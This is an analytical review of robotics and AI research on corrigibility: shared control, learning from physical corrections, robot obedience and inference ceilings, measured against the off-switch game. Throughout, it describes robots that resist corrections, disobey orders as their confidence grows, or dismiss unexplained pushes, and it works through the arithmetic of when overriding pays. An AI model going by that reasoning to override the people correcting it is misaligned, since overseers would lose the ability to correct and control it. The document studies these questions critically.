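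In the second study, which used a harder task, participants steered a fork over one of three bites of food with a joystick that controlled only two directions of movement at a time. The researchers analysed data from 22 people, who tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot picked the bite itself. Hindsight optimization led to more successful attempts than blending or direct control, and participants ranked it above blending. Their sense of control fell with each increase in autonomy. Participants tended to prefer direct control to full autonomy, even though full autonomy was fastest. One complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

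The feeding study also contains the best evidence of how this robot treats a correction. Hindsight optimization had a slightly higher success rate than full autonomy, although the difference was not significant. Javdani and colleagues think it did better because users could adjust the fork when the camera had misjudged where the food was. The robot wasn't designed to allow this, and they acknowledge that it keeps pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user steers it away, although some users still managed to adjust it.

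The robot resisted the user even though she was right. It may have known exactly which bite she wanted, but it had the bite's position wrong. Its belief covered only the choice between goals, so it couldn't interpret her push as evidence that its target was a centimetre off. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such cases and reducing the assistance, which would add a rule for yielding that the planner doesn't supply.

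In the third study, people tied ribbons round four boxes while a two-armed robot stamped the same boxes. A predict-then-act robot waited until it was 50 per cent confident about which box the person would do next, chose a different one, and then stopped watching her until it had finished. The hindsight robot kept watching and changed its plan when she changed hers. Its arm never came within 8 centimetres of her hand, which the researchers counted as a collision, whereas the predict-then-act robot's arm was that close 0.44 per cent of the time. The whole task took longer with the hindsight robot, about 66 seconds compared with 61. Here the robot does keep out of the person's way because of what it infers about her goal, but she is not trying to correct it, and it can't prevent her from choosing a box.

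A robot might also take full control of the motion and use the person's commands only to infer her goal. Aronson and Short tested this with 24 people in a computer game where players steered a spiked ball to pop bubbles. With α at 1, the arrow keys affected the ball only by changing the program's belief about which bubble the player was after. Players popped more bubbles than with less assistance, but many stopped trying to communicate. Ten described pressing keys at random, compared with one under direct control, and eight described giving as little input as possible, compared with none under direct control. One said the ball found the bubbles "as long as I was pressing buttons".

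This matters for the argument for deference because a robot gains from waiting only if the human's input depends on what she wants. A robot that takes all the control may teach its user that her input makes no difference, and it can then learn less about what she wants from her later commands. The game probably exaggerates the effect, because every bubble was worth the same and the players had no reason to insist on a particular one. Someone who wants the marshmallow would have more reason to keep trying to direct the robot to it.

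### An assistance game that counts corrections as mistakes

One shared-control paper, *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022), explicitly states its problem as an assistance game (CIRL). The user has a task θ that the robot doesn't know, both receive the same reward, and the robot updates its belief about θ from the user's joystick commands.

They were interested instead in what a new user doesn't know, which is the convention the robot uses to interpret commands, a mapping from tasks to inputs. Suppose a notepad and a marker are side by side. If the user aims straight at the notepad, the robot can't tell which object she wants. It could tell immediately if she pushed up for the notepad and down for the marker, but nobody has told her to do that.

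Their robot teaches the convention by moving. It finds the most likely task, then chooses the movement that would have been the clearest signal for that task if the user had made it. The movement may sacrifice only a limited amount of value, so it still helps. If the most likely task is reaching the notepad, the robot moves the arm upward on the way there, and the user may learn to push up next time. In the original CIRL paper the human had a reason to act in ways that taught the robot, and here the robot also teaches the human how to do that better.

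Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with 27 people, who used a joystick to steer a robot arm. Nine used the teaching robot, nine used an ordinary assistive robot, and nine used the ordinary robot with written descriptions of its convention. Success meant completing the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average user. People with the teaching robot did better than those with the ordinary robot alone at all three arrangements of the objects, and better than those with written descriptions at two of the three. They also did better than both other groups when the convention was deliberately odd, with small left-and-right movements meaning "open the drawer" and larger ones meaning "reach for the soup can". But what they learned barely carried over to a new arrangement in which the robot gave no help.

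One of the nine people who worked with the teaching robot never adapted. When the arm deviated from the direct route, this participant pushed the opposite way to cancel the guidance and went straight to the goal. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest that such users also need written instructions that explain why the robot is altering their motion.

That may be right, but it treats the objection as a misunderstanding. In the notepad example, a user who pushes down to cancel the upward movement is sending the signal for the marker, so the robot could take her correction as evidence that she wants the marker when she dislikes the detour. Its set of possible objectives includes notepads and markers but not "go straight there". The paper's analysis of learning likewise counts joystick inputs that don't match the convention as errors and treats correcting the robot as effort that the user should be spared.

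The robot never decides whether to accept a correction either. It acts on the single most likely task and calculates the value of each movement as if it would finish the task without human help. Its blending rule takes the user's command into account whatever the robot believes. This is a legitimate CIRL game, and the paper keeps the framework's account of communication. The framework's reason for deferring to the user is absent because the game contains no decision it could apply to.

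### When none of the known goals fits

Robots that choose from a list of goals can become nearly certain of a goal the user does not have. Suppose a robot knows only of goals A and B, and the user is heading for C. Each of her commands might have a probability of 0.03 if she wanted A and 0.01 if she wanted B. A explains her commands poorly, but three times better than B does. After five commands the robot's belief in A is 99.6 per cent, because Bayes' rule makes the probabilities of the listed goals sum to one.

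In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) traced a direct path with a simulated robot arm to a goal that the robot didn't know about. The robot's belief in one of its known goals quickly rose to 1, and a rule that tied α to belief would have given the robot all the control.

Zurek and colleagues solve this by measuring how well each goal explains the user's behaviour in absolute terms. They use β, the parameter for how reliably a noisily rational human pursues her goal. Most shared-control methods fix β in advance, but they estimate it separately for each goal, adapting an idea from work on physical corrections. The estimate for goal A is high if the user's path is close to the best route to A, and low if she would have to be a very poor driver to be heading there. When the estimate is low for every goal on the list, the most likely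 explanation is that she wants something else.

The estimate for the most likely goal then sets the robot's share of control:

α = max(0, 1 − 1/β)

The robot's share of control is 0.8 when β is 5 and zero when β is 1 or below. If β falls below a threshold for every known goal, the robot asks the user to demonstrate the new task and adds it to its list of known goals.

In a study with 11 users, most of whom had a technical background, this method was about as good as blending when the robot knew the goal. When the robot didn't know the goal, users made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with blending, which pulled them toward the wrong goal. When the robot handed back control, it was about as useful as no assistance, and users rated it poorly until it had learned the new task from five demonstrations. The researchers ran the study in simulation because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and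 they showed participants the path to follow, so participants weren't pursuing their own goals.

Of all these robots, this one has the most useful kind of doubt, because an objection can lead it to conclude that its whole list is wrong. The fork-steering robot could not consider that possibility. But a formula again sets how much control the robot hands over. It doesn't hand over control because it expects the user to do better, and it would hand over just as much to a user whose commands were random. Dragan co-wrote this paper and both of the founding papers on assistance games, but this paper cites neither of them.

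Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can mistake a very unsteady user who wants a familiar goal for someone attempting a new task. It would then withdraw its help, perhaps from the people who need it most. To weigh the value of deferring, a robot would have to judge whether the user is likely to do better alone, and it cannot determine that from this estimate of β.

### A robot that could ignore its user

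In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) let their robot choose whether to yield, which the robots described so far can't really do. They object that earlier work by Javdani and colleagues assumes the user always picks the right goal. A user might choose an unstable grasp or stack something heavy on something fragile. In their example, the right one of two bottles is the better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. The robot has this information, but the user steers the arm toward the left bottle.

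If the user is willing to change her mind, the robot should head for the right-hand bottle and let her follow. If she insists on the left one, the robot should comply, because otherwise she may lose trust in it and stop using it. The robot doesn't know how adaptable she is or what her current goal is, so it estimates both from her commands.

In this model, only the robot's actions move the arm, not the joystick. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded only for the task would therefore go to the better bottle every time, "ignoring human inputs altogether". A robot carrying a table with someone, by contrast, has to cooperate to get the job done, because a stubborn partner can hold the table still. To make the shared-control robot comply, Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty to its reward for every step on which the user thinks it is pursuing a different goal from hers.

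Suppose the better bottle is worth 10, the user's choice is worth 6, the trip takes five steps, and the penalty is 1 for each step of disagreement. If she will never switch, insisting is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and complying is worth 6, so the robot complies. If she will switch after two steps, insisting is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the robot insists. With no penalty, it would insist in both cases. Even with the penalty, it would insist in both cases if the better bottle were worth 12, because 12 − 5 = 7 is more than 6.

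Uncertainty can make this robot less willing to yield. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to switch after one step of disagreement or never to switch. Disagreeing for one step and then deciding is worth 9 if she switches and 5 if she doesn't, so it averages 7, while complying at once is worth 6. The robot therefore pushes back first to find out which she will do, although it would comply immediately if it knew she was stubborn. In the off-switch game, uncertainty makes the robot wait for the human because she may know that its plan is bad, but this robot is uncertain only about whether the user will give way.

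In an experiment with 51 people clearing a table, Nikolaidis and colleagues found that teams performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the user's preference, while users' trust remained high. That is a benefit if the robot is right about which goal is better. But the model assumes that the robot is right, so when a user insists on the left-hand bottle, the robot complies but still calculates that her choice is wrong, and she can never persuade it that she had a good reason.

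The robot would still be complying to avoid annoying the user, even if the penalty is part of what she wants because people dislike being overruled. Treating the penalty that way would bring the robot's payoff closer to hers, but the robot would comply just as readily if it were certain about everything.

### Applying the four conditions

The table applies the four-condition test to each method.

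| Method | Is the robot's payoff the user's? | Does it allow that its plan may be bad for her? | Does it plan on learning from corrections? | Can it bypass her, and why doesn't it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy blending | It pursues the predicted goal, but no payoff sets α | Only through a confidence score | No | It has no choice, because a formula sets α |
| Hindsight optimization (Javdani and colleagues) | Yes, as modelled | Yes, but only among listed goals | No, it expects to learn the goal anyway | It has no explicit choice, and may push against her in practice |
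| Teaching a convention (Jonnavittula and Losey) | Yes | Its belief does, but it acts on the likeliest task | No | It has no choice, because a blending rule combines the commands |
| Situational confidence (Zurek and colleagues) | It pursues the inferred goal, but no payoff sets α | Yes, including that every listed goal is wrong | No, though it learns from them afterward | It has no choice, because a formula sets α |
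| Mutual adaptation (Nikolaidis and colleagues) | No, it has its own ranking of goals and a penalty for disagreement | No, it knows which goal is better | Only about her goal and her adaptability | It can, and complies to avoid the penalty |

No method meets all four conditions, but the methods in the table include most of the necessary parts. Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot decides whether to yield, Zurek and colleagues' robot can lower its confidence in its whole list of goals, and Javdani and colleagues' robot scores outcomes by the user's cost function. A robot that combined these features would choose α by estimating how much the user's next command was likely to improve the result for her.

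As in the off-switch game with equal stakes, whether the robot should let the user stop it would depend on which of them is more likely to be wrong. A robot that is 90 per cent sure it is about to grasp the right object should let the user stop it if she misjudges one case in twenty, but go ahead if she misjudges three in twenty.

This is easy to calculate for one decision but hard for an arm that makes 50 decisions a second, each affecting what the user does next. Javdani and colleagues describe the mutual-adaptation model, which already plans around the user's reactions, as computationally intractable for continuous movement. The difficulty of the computation may explain some of what these papers leave out, but it can't explain why a robot would need to push a correctly placed fork back to the wrong spot.

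## What does a robot that learns from physical pushes do with a correction?

The fork-steering robot kept pulling toward the wrong spot because it could only interpret its user's commands as choices between bites. A robot can learn more than that from a push on its arm. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) argued that people who push a robot are usually telling it something about how it should do its task. In their example, an arm carries a coffee mug too high above a table and a person pushes it down. Most robots would give way and then return to their planned path, so the person would have to keep pushing until the task was over. Bajcsy and colleagues built an arm that changes its objective after the push and carries the mug low for the rest of the trip.

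Learning from physical pushes comes closer than anything in shared control to treating a correction as evidence about the objective. But only the learning involves uncertainty, and the arm gives way to the push for a separate reason.

### From a push to new weights

Bajcsy and colleagues model the problem as a POMDP. The hidden objective θ is a list of weights on measurable features of the motion, such as the mug's height or its distance from the person. The robot's reward is the weighted sum of the features minus a penalty for the person's effort. The robot models her pushes as noisily rational, meaning that she is more likely to make pushes that lead to higher reward.

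*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same work, notes that the most general version of this problem is a CIRL game. It also explains that the older approach, which treats pushes as random disturbances, assumes that any given push is equally likely whatever the person wants. A robot that makes this assumption learns as little from a push as the robot in the off-switch game learns from a random veto.

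Solving the POMDP exactly would take far too long for an arm that must react within about a second, so the robot uses a shortcut. It first works out what path the person seems to want:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

Here ξ_R is the planned path and ξ_H is the path that the push implies. U_H is the force of the push at the moment it happens and zero at all other times, μ scales its effect, and A determines how the effect spreads along the path. The pushed point moves and nearby points move with it, while the two ends of the path stay where they are.

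The robot then totals each feature along both paths, written Φ, and shifts its estimated weights by the difference:

new θ̂ = old θ̂ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift. Suppose the robot tracks two features, each scored from 0 to 1 over the whole path, and α is 0.5.

| | Closeness to the table | Distance from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.3 | 0.6 |
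| Path implied by the push | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Difference | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Old weight | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| New weight | 0.3 | 0.55 |

With the old weights, the planned path scores 0.39 and the lower one 0.37, which is why the robot was carrying the mug high. With the new weights, the planned path scores 0.42 and the lower one 0.485. The robot now searches for the path that scores best under the new weights, and this may be neither of the two. Because it has changed its objective and not just its path, it can apply the correction elsewhere. If the person pushes it closer to one table, it will also move closer to the next one.

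The update also lowered the weight on keeping away from the person, because her push moved the mug slightly toward her, probably by accident. It is hard to push an arm with many joints in a way that changes only one feature, so in a 2018 sequel the same four researchers had the robot update only the feature that the push changed most. In the example, the weight on closeness still rises to 0.3, but the weight on distance from the person stays at 0.6. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tends to pull the cup toward her body by accident. She had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

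### Why the arm gives way

The person can move the arm because it runs an impedance controller, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. If the spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons holds the arm 10 centimetres off its path. When she lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to whatever path is now planned. Engineers choose the stiffness in advance, and it doesn't depend on the estimated weights. The same force therefore moves the arm just as far when its plan is right, or when someone bumps into it by accident.

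We can check this by making the robot certain of the objective, as the test of the deference rationale suggests. In the derivation, α is also the variance of the robot's prior belief about each weight, so a robot that is certain has an α near zero. Pushes then no longer change its weights, and Losey and colleagues' method becomes ordinary impedance control, with the arm yielding exactly as before. So uncertainty explains what the robot does after a push, but not why it yields during one.

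In practice, the robot may finish replanning while the person is still pushing, so she feels the arm change course. Losey and colleagues deliberately kept some resistance in the arm so that she could feel whether it still needed correcting. They could have replanned from wherever she had pushed the arm, but then it would never have resisted her.

In the model, the torque at each joint is the sum of the robot's and the person's, so a robot free to choose any torque could cancel her push. If the robot is uncertain about the objective, it needs the information in her push, but that probably wouldn't be enough reason not to cancel it, because a rigid arm with force sensors could in principle hold its position, measure the push and learn from it anyway. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the human's decision both informs the robot and determines what happens.

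A better reason to give way is that a person's push improves the motion immediately, before the robot has worked out what she wants. A robot that took this into account could find that soft joints served her better than stiff ones. Bajcsy and colleagues didn't want a robot that relied on people to move it, so they left this effect out of its planning and had it treat pushes only as information. That is sensible for a robot meant to save people effort, but it leaves out the most direct benefit of letting someone correct it.

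Other engineers have made the stiffness adjustable. Losey and colleagues describe a controller from 2016, based on game theory, that becomes less stiff when the person pushes harder. Its objective still includes staying close to a predefined path, and it learns how to weigh that against the person's effort and its own. It doesn't account for the possibility that the path is wrong.

### What the user studies found

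Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup in three tasks. It started each task with the wrong objective, which made it tilt the cup, carry it too high or move it over a laptop. The comparison robot used the same compliant controller, so it also gave way to pushes, but it didn't learn from them. The study therefore measured only the value of learning from pushes.

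People pushed the learning robot with significantly less force and for less time, and it followed the desired path more closely. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, and how well it collaborated at 4.8, compared with 1.8. They didn't find it more predictable. One participant said that with a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

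These differences are large, but the robot's original path was always wrong, and participants always knew the desired one because the researchers had shown them both before each task. The researchers also told them to correct the robot with as little contact as possible. The study gives good evidence that such corrections are informative. It doesn't show how a robot should treat someone who might be mistaken, which is the case that makes the off-switch argument difficult.

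In a second study, 12 people taught the arm either with every feature updating at once or with one feature at a time. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, the robot that updated one feature at a time learned more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo what they had taught it. But they didn't spend significantly less time or force teaching it, and overall the path it followed was no closer to the ideal. Losey and colleagues suspect that the restriction matters more as the teaching gets more complicated.

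### One estimate in place of a belief

In the POMDP, the robot has a full belief about the weights, but the working robot keeps only the most probable set because tracking a belief over continuous weights is too slow. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, criticise this shortcut, which they and their colleagues had used the year before. They write that such a robot "falsely assumes that it completely understands the human's preferences after each correction". In the terms of the off-switch game, its belief has zero variance, so it has nothing to gain by waiting for someone who might err. It still updates its estimate after every push, but each time it plans as if the new estimate were certainly right.

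Restoring the robot's belief over possible objectives would not be enough to restore its reason to defer, because the CIRL paper proved that a robot that expects no further corrections acts on its average objective. If the weight on closeness to the table is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the robot chooses the same path as it would if it knew the weight was 0.3.

The robot's belief about the objective matters for deference only if the robot plans on being corrected. This robot, like Javdani and colleagues', plans as if it were alone and would learn the objective anyway. A simulation by Losey and colleagues suggests that a belief adds little under that assumption. One version of the robot kept probabilities for two possible objectives, starting with only 10 per cent on the right one, while the other kept a single estimate. When the simulated person behaved as the robot's model predicted,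 the robot fell short of ideal performance by 0.55 on a normalised scale with the belief and 0.62 without it.

Losey and O'Malley do give the robot a use for its uncertainty. They track it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate together with its margin of error. If a person pushes the arm away from a laptop near a table, the robot becomes confident that it should avoid the laptop but remains unsure about the table. While still learning, the robot can choose a starting position, or the layout of a virtual environment, so that the next correction reduces its uncertainty the most. Once the person stops giving corrections, it can avoid the table altogether to be safe.

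Unlike the shared-control robots, this robot plans on learning from corrections. But while it is learning, it chooses situations to reduce its own uncertainty, and once it is working, it has nobody to defer to. It never has to choose between carrying on with a plan and letting someone stop it.

Later work has focused on getting more information from each correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has the robot interpret several pushes together, since a person may need more than one to express a single wish. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines pushes with other kinds of teaching.

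### When no known feature explains the push

The update rule assumes that whatever the person wants is on the robot's list of features. Suppose the robot tracks only the cup's height, and the person twists the arm because the cup is tilting. Her hand also lowers the arm a little, so the robot infers that she wants the cup lower. She then has to correct the height too, and the robot can end up moving the cup up and down while the cup stays tilted.

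Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, which extends *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), found a way for the robot to notice this. It calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares that with the push it felt. If the person pushed much harder than she needed to, she was probably trying to change something else. The estimate is

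β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u_H is her push, u* is the smallest push with the same effect on the known features, k is the number of dimensions in which she can push and λ is the cost of effort. With k = 2 and λ = 1, a push of 1.1 units where 1 would have been enough gives a β̂ of about 4.8. A push of 3 units with the same effect gives 0.125.

The robot converts β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push, using recorded pushes for which the researchers knew whether they did. It shrinks the update more when that probability is lower. Suppose the push in the earlier table was really an attempt to level the cup, and the robot puts the probability at only 10 per cent. The weight on closeness then rises from 0.1 to 0.12 instead of 0.3, and the weight on distance falls from 0.6 to 0.595. The original path scores 0.393 and the lower path 0.382, so the robot returns to its original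 path.

This robot therefore disregards the person when it doubts its own model. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that for a robot that works close to someone who corrects it now and then, it may be appropriate to "simply dismiss human corrections that it cannot explain". When the person and robot are doing a job together, such as moving an object, they suggest that the robot stop and ask for clarification if its confidence is low under every objective it knows. In shared control, Zurek and colleagues used a similar confidence estimate to hand control back to the user. The estimate doesn't determine which response the robot should make, so the designer has to choose.

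Dismissing the push is still better than learning the wrong lesson from it. Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, who corrected the height or the angle of a cup. In half the tasks the robot had no feature for what they were correcting. In those tasks, a robot that could dismiss pushes followed the desired motion significantly more closely than one that learned fully from every push. In the other tasks the two performed about equally. People noticed less unintended learning in the robot that could dismiss pushes, but they didn't rate it significantly higher on doing the task the way they wanted, which isn't surprising, since it had no way to learn what was wrong.

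The method can also give human input too much weight or too little. People who demonstrated keeping a cup away from their bodies sometimes kept it away from a laptop too, and the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. Like Zurek and colleagues' robot, it may therefore misjudge an unsteady user and so learn less from her.

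The more basic difficulty for deference is how the robot models a push it can't explain. It assumes that the features of such a push are random noise around those of its current path, so the push is no evidence that the path is bad. But in the same model, pushing takes effort, so the person presumably had a reason to do it. A robot could account for this by also estimating the chance that its current path is bad in some way it has no feature for. An unexplained push would raise that chance, and stopping to ask could then be worth more than carrying on, even though the robot still couldn't tell what was wrong.

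Bobu and colleagues cite the CIRL paper only to set aside the analysis of the interaction as a game. They do not cite *The Off-Switch Game*, and neither do Bajcsy and colleagues or Losey and colleagues, although Dragan co-wrote all of these papers.

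## Does better goal inference make a robot easier to correct?

A robot that is good at inferring goals should be easy to correct when it has misunderstood what its user wants. But as it becomes surer of her objective, it has more reason to treat an unexpected order as a mistake. So whether better inference helps her depends on whether the robot or the user is wrong, and on whether the robot's model allows for that error.

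### Obedience falls as the robot learns

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a human's order before it acts, and can then obey or do something else. The human and the robot share a reward, but only the human knows what it is. The reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, and the robot estimates the weights from the human's orders.

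"Should Robots be Obedient?" defines obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward a robot earns compared with one that follows every order. A robot can have a positive autonomy advantage only if it sometimes disobeys, since otherwise it would do exactly what the obedient robot does.

Suppose a robot fetches drinks for an owner who orders the drink she prefers four times in five. It starts with no idea whether she prefers coffee or tea. After three orders for coffee, it gives coffee a probability of 98.5 per cent. If she then orders tea, the probability falls only to 94 per cent, so the robot brings coffee. If she does prefer coffee, the robot will eventually bring it almost every time, while an obedient robot would bring it four times in five.

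Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They drew random weights for ten features at the start of each run. At every step the robot had ten new actions available, and a noisily rational human ordered one of them. The robot got more reward than an obedient one. As it learned, its advantage approached the maximum possible, and it obeyed less often until it followed only the orders that were best. With a less reliable human, the robot took longer to learn but gained more in the end, because the human made more mistakes for it to avoid.

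"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proves that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Similarly, in the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of an action's value has reason to wait for the human only if she is rational. But the off-switch robot lets the human decide by waiting, while the robot in the obedience model always makes the decision itself. It follows an order only if the ordered action looks best after it has used the order to update its estimate of the human's goals.

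The robot's obedience also depends on how it makes the estimate. Suppose the drinks robot starts 90 per cent sure that its owner prefers coffee, and her first order is for tea. If it assumes she misorders one time in five, it is still 69 per cent sure she prefers coffee and brings that. If it assumes she misorders one time in twenty, it brings tea. A robot that uses maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make her orders most probable and ignores any prior belief, brings tea in both cases.

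Milli and colleagues proved that a maximum-likelihood robot follows a noisily rational human's first order if any robot that acts on an estimate of her weights would. Its choices also stay the same if it misjudges how reliable she is. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property. They suggest that designers might prefer the maximum-likelihood robot because it errs on the side of obedience while it knows little. Its obedience still declines as it receives more orders.

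A robot can also become disobedient because its model of the owner's reward is missing a feature. Suppose a car can drive slowly, at a medium speed or fast, and the robot assumes that its owner's reward is some weight multiplied by speed. Fast is best if the weight is positive, and slow is best if it is negative. No weight makes medium the single best choice, so the robot has no reason to follow an order for medium, however often she repeats it. She might be giving that order to balance speed against comfort, but the robot's model doesn't include comfort.

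In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct list, and still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. An extra feature gives the robot another way to explain an order that it might otherwise treat as a mistake. Milli and colleagues conclude that a designer who is unsure should give the robot too many features rather than too few.

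They also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys its first ten orders regardless of its own estimate of the best action. For each order, it fits feature weights to that order alone and checks whether those weights would recommend it. With the right features, some set of weights can nearly always justify a single order. If the check fails too often, the robot treats its model as wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot earned more reward than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did as well when no features were missing.

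The arm built by Bobu and colleagues did the opposite when it couldn't explain a push, and learned nothing from it. Both responses make sense in their settings. An order in the obedience model specifies a complete action that the robot can carry out without understanding it, whereas a push on an arm gives much less information about what the rest of the motion should be. But obeying unexplained orders is a rule that the designer adds for cases where the robot's own reasoning fails, so it works only if somebody expected the failure.

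### When nothing the human does can change the outcome

The drinks robot disobeyed because it had good evidence against the order. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use an example with blocks to show how a robot can also fail to respond when the human has made no mistake and the robot's list of goals is complete.

Two blocks are already stacked. The human will add a third block, then the robot will add a fourth, and each can place a block on top or at the side. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

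Suppose the robot uses ordinary IRL, so it assumes that the human acts as if she were building alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to put her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both positions are equally good, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. Let *b* be the probability that the robot gave the wide shape beforehand. After it sees her put a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

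new belief in the wide shape = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

Her move can't make the robot more confident than this, even if the robot assumes that she never makes a mistake, because a flawless builder of the tall shape might have made the same move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Such a ceiling exists whenever an action that is best for the human's real goal is also best for another goal on the list.

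If *b* is 0.2, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to one third. It still assigns the tall shape twice the probability, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have ruled out the wide shape and put its block at the side, which also completes the tall shape. So if she wants the wide shape and *b* is below one third, neither of her moves will get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this robot as "short-term incorrigible", even though it shares her reward, starts out uncertain and updates its belief correctly under its model of her.

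The result depends partly on which moves the game allows. The human can't remove a block, tell the robot to wait or switch it off. The analysis also excludes strange moves, such as placing a block far from the others, because a human pursuing either goal would be very unlikely to make them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remark that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence in its model and choose not to act. A user who couldn't get the wide shape might therefore still stop the robot from building the tall one by making a move that doesn't fit its model, though this would be a poor way to have to correct a machine.

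### How a teaching human gets past the ceiling

Their solution is for the robot to assume that the human chooses her move partly to inform it. They build up this assumption in four steps:

1. Imagine a human who builds as if alone.
2. Imagine a robot that interprets her in that way and usually, but not always, picks the action it thinks best.
3. Imagine a human who knows how that robot would respond and chooses the move that leads to the best result.
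4. Build a real robot that interprets its user as the human in step 3.

Suppose each correctly placed block is worth 1 and each misplaced block costs 1. With *b* at 0.2 and the imagined robot's reliability parameter at 1, the paper's equations give these average scores for the human in step 3:

| What the human wants | Her block at the side | Her block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
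| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants the wide shape still chooses the side. But one who wants the tall shape now has a reason to choose the top, since that removes the imagined robot's doubt and makes a mistake less likely, so the two goals no longer share a best move. As the assumed human becomes perfectly reliable, the robot in step 4 becomes certain that a block at the side means the wide shape. It then puts its own block at the side too, whatever it believed before her move, unless it had ruled out the wide shape.

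The imagined robot has to make occasional mistakes for this to work. If it always chose the best action according to its belief, it would complete the tall shape after either move, and the human in step 3 would have no preference between them. The fewer mistakes it makes, the weaker her preference. At a reliability of 10 instead of 1, a human who wants the wide shape gains only about 0.0025 points by choosing the side. She must be extremely sensitive to such small differences for her move to show her goal clearly.

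Her reliability also matters when the imagined robot is fairly noisy. When the imagined robot's parameter is 1 and *b* is 0.2, a block at the side raises the real robot's belief in the wide shape to about 95 per cent if her parameter is 10. If hers is also 1, the belief rises to only 31 per cent, which is no better than the ceiling.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game, provided that both players are perfectly rational in the limit and the game meets two conditions. First, every goal must have at least one best move for the human in step 3, and no two goals may share a best move. Second, when the human makes such a move, the pair must do as well as they would have if the robot had known the goal from the start. They call a game that meets these conditions action-separable.

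The paperclip game from the first section doesn't meet the condition on what the human gives up, because she gave up 0.02 on her own move to tell the robot what to make. The other condition requires the human to have at least as many different moves as there are goals. That is easy with two shapes, but impossible with the more than 10^400 possible houses in the Minecraft game. In some games, one move fits several goals, so it rules out some goals without identifying the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave these games for later work.

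When the conditions hold, the method takes little computation. Their algorithm finds the best moves for each goal and checks that the moves don't overlap between goals and can be used without making the task go worse. It then returns a list that matches each of these moves to one goal. The computation grows only with the number of goals multiplied by the numbers of human and robot actions, so they think a robot could do it while operating.

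Like the hindsight planner in shared control, the algorithm assumes that the robot will know the goal after one step. In an action-separable game the assumption is correct, because the human's move identifies the goal if she follows the code.

The evidence so far is numerical. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac plotted the two robots' beliefs in the block game for a range of starting beliefs and assumed levels of human reliability, and the curves match the theorems. Their experiments have not yet required a person to discover or use the code, and they did not use a physical robot.

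### Being steerable and being stoppable

The resulting robot is corrigible in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's sense, because the human can steer it to any goal on the list, whatever it first believed. The ordinary IRL robot lacked this useful property. But the new robot is certain of the goal after one move, and that certainty would remove the reason the off-switch game gives a robot to wait for a human who might err.

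The block game doesn't raise this problem because it ends once the robot has moved. The robot also doesn't decide whether to defer, because the rules have the human move first and the robot can't prevent her move. Of the four conditions in the test, the game has the shared payoff and the informative human, but no bypass option.

They do not analyse what happens when the human errs or changes her mind, but their model has some implications for this. Suppose only one user in twenty wants the wide shape, and users know the code but place the wrong block one time in ten. A robot that always follows the code builds the right shape 90 per cent of the time, while one that ignores its users and always builds the tall shape is right 95 per cent of the time. If the robot using the code knew how often people made this mistake, a block at the side would raise its belief in the wide shape to only 32 per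 cent, so it would still build the tall shape.

This is the threshold from the off-switch game with equal stakes. She is guaranteed to be able to steer the robot, whatever it believes at the start, because it assumes that she never slips. If it allows for slips, it will override her when its starting belief is strong enough.

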